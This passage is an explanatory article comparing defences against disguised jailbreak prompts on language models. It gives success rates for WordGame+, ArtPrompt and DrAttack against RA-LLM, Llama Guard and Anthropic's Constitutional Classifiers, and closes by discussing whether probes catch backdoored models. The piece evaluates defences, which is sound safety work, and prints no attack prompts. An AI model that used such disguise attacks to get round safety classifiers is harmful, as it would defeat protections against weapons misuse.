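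In one experiment, Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all refused the undisguised requests, so their own safety training was working. WordGame+, the stronger version of the attack, still succeeded on 77.5% of AdvBench requests against GPT-4 and 97.1% against Llama 2, with up to five attempts per request.

Zhang and colleagues then tested RA-LLM directly by applying it to jailbreak attempts that had succeeded against Claude 3, a model Anthropic released in 2024. They also tested Llama Guard, a Meta classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, and ran the same tests on two earlier attacks, ArtPrompt and DrAttack.

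| Attack on Claude 3 | Success, no defence (all of AdvBench) | Success with RA-LLM (a tenth of AdvBench) | Success with Llama Guard (a tenth of AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArtPrompt | 11.5% | 12% | 10% |
| DrAttack | 36.4% | 30% | 10% |
| WordGame+ | 83.1% | 76% | 67% |

In an experiment on the parts of the attack, WordGame+ also scored 76% on the smaller set without a defence. RA-LLM therefore appears to have blocked none of the successful attempts, while Llama Guard blocked roughly one in eight.

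ArtPrompt rarely worked on Claude 3 even without RA-LLM, and its success rate was about the same with the defence, so the low figure is not a success for RA-LLM. The undefended figures for ArtPrompt and DrAttack come from the full set of requests, so the comparison is rough, but there is little sign that RA-LLM stopped many attempts of any kind. Llama Guard did much better against DrAttack.

### A flawed method or a weak checker

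The test used a tenth of AdvBench, about 52 requests, so the 76% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The gap between RA-LLM and Llama Guard on WordGame+ is about five requests. Zhang and colleagues applied the defences only to attempts that had already succeeded, so an attacker could not try again after a rejection. Both defences might have done worse in a live test.

The bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues used RA-LLM's default Vicuna model to check prompts aimed at Claude 3, although RA-LLM is supposed to use the model it protects. Vicuna is older and less capable than Claude 3, and its safety training is relatively weak. It may have failed to decode the disguised requests, or decoded them and not refused. Claude 3 might have refused enough of the same shortened copies for RA-LLM to reject the prompts.

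Random dropping could also be at fault. It can remove distracting text, but it cannot supply a harmful word that was never in the prompt, so every shortened copy of a disguised request is still disguised. Some copies may also be too damaged for any model to understand, and a confused reply does not count as a refusal unless it opens with an apology.

The published result fits both explanations. Telling them apart would require running RA-LLM with Claude 3 as its own checker and recording how Vicuna responds to the undamaged prompts. The weakness would be in the method if Claude 3 answered most of the shortened copies, and in Vicuna if Claude 3 refused them.

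In the *AISafetyLab* comparison, Vicuna was both the target and the checker, and RA-LLM still stopped few translated requests. This suggests that using the same model for both jobs is not always enough, although translation is a different kind of disguise and a stronger model might do better.

### Classifiers that read the request and the answer

A disguised request helps an attacker only if the model eventually gives a harmful answer, and a defender can check that answer as well as the prompt. Developers now train separate classifiers to do this. The quality of the training matters a great deal. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports a test with 18,790 jailbreak prompts in which the best existing classifier blocked only 57.5% of them, compared with 81.6% of plainly unsafe prompts. The paper's own system, designed to decipher disguised prompts, blocked 94% of the jailbreaks.

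Anthropic's system began with *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on written rules about what is harmful. They increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased computation by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a public contest to break the system found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many forbidden questions.

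Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that an answer in coded language could look harmless to a classifier that had not read the prompt. They replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt along with the answer as the model writes it.

This was safer but required more computation, so they added a lighter first check. In the final system, a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, monitors every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. In a separate test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break the defences, the best probe alone let through only about 1.4% of attacks.

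| System | Cost relative to the first generation | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The clearest improvement is in the cost of running the model, to which the final system adds less than 1% if the original estimate of 23.7% still applies. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but their version of the first-generation system had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of that difference did not come from the new design.

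The gain in security is also less certain than it looks from the table. People trying to break the final system spent about 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. At the first generation's rate, one would expect about four, with about a 12% chance of one or none. They found no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the contest found some for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

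All these tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's system, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, is similarly specialised. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, and a second one that uses more compute then examines it. The block rates are not directly comparable with RA-LLM's results on AdvBench, which covers harms as varied as theft and racism. The refusal rates need the same caution as RA-LLM's results on Bing searches, because most real traffic is far from any forbidden subject. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the external classifiers did.

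Trained classifiers are a better defense against disguised requests than RA-LLM. They do not rely on the protected model to refuse, and they can catch a request whose meaning becomes clear only in the answer. They also take much less computation than processing 20 extra copies of each harmless prompt, as RA-LLM does. RA-LLM's remaining advantage is that a small operator can add it to an existing model without writing rules or training anything.

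The probe does bring back some of RA-LLM's dependence on the protected model, because it reads that model's activations and selects which exchanges go to the larger classifier. If a backdoor makes harmful requests look harmless internally, the probe might miss them too. The evidence is mixed. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that in controlled experiments, similar probes have almost perfectly detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave, even when the probes were trained without the secret signal. Cunningham and colleagues did not test their system on a backdoored model.
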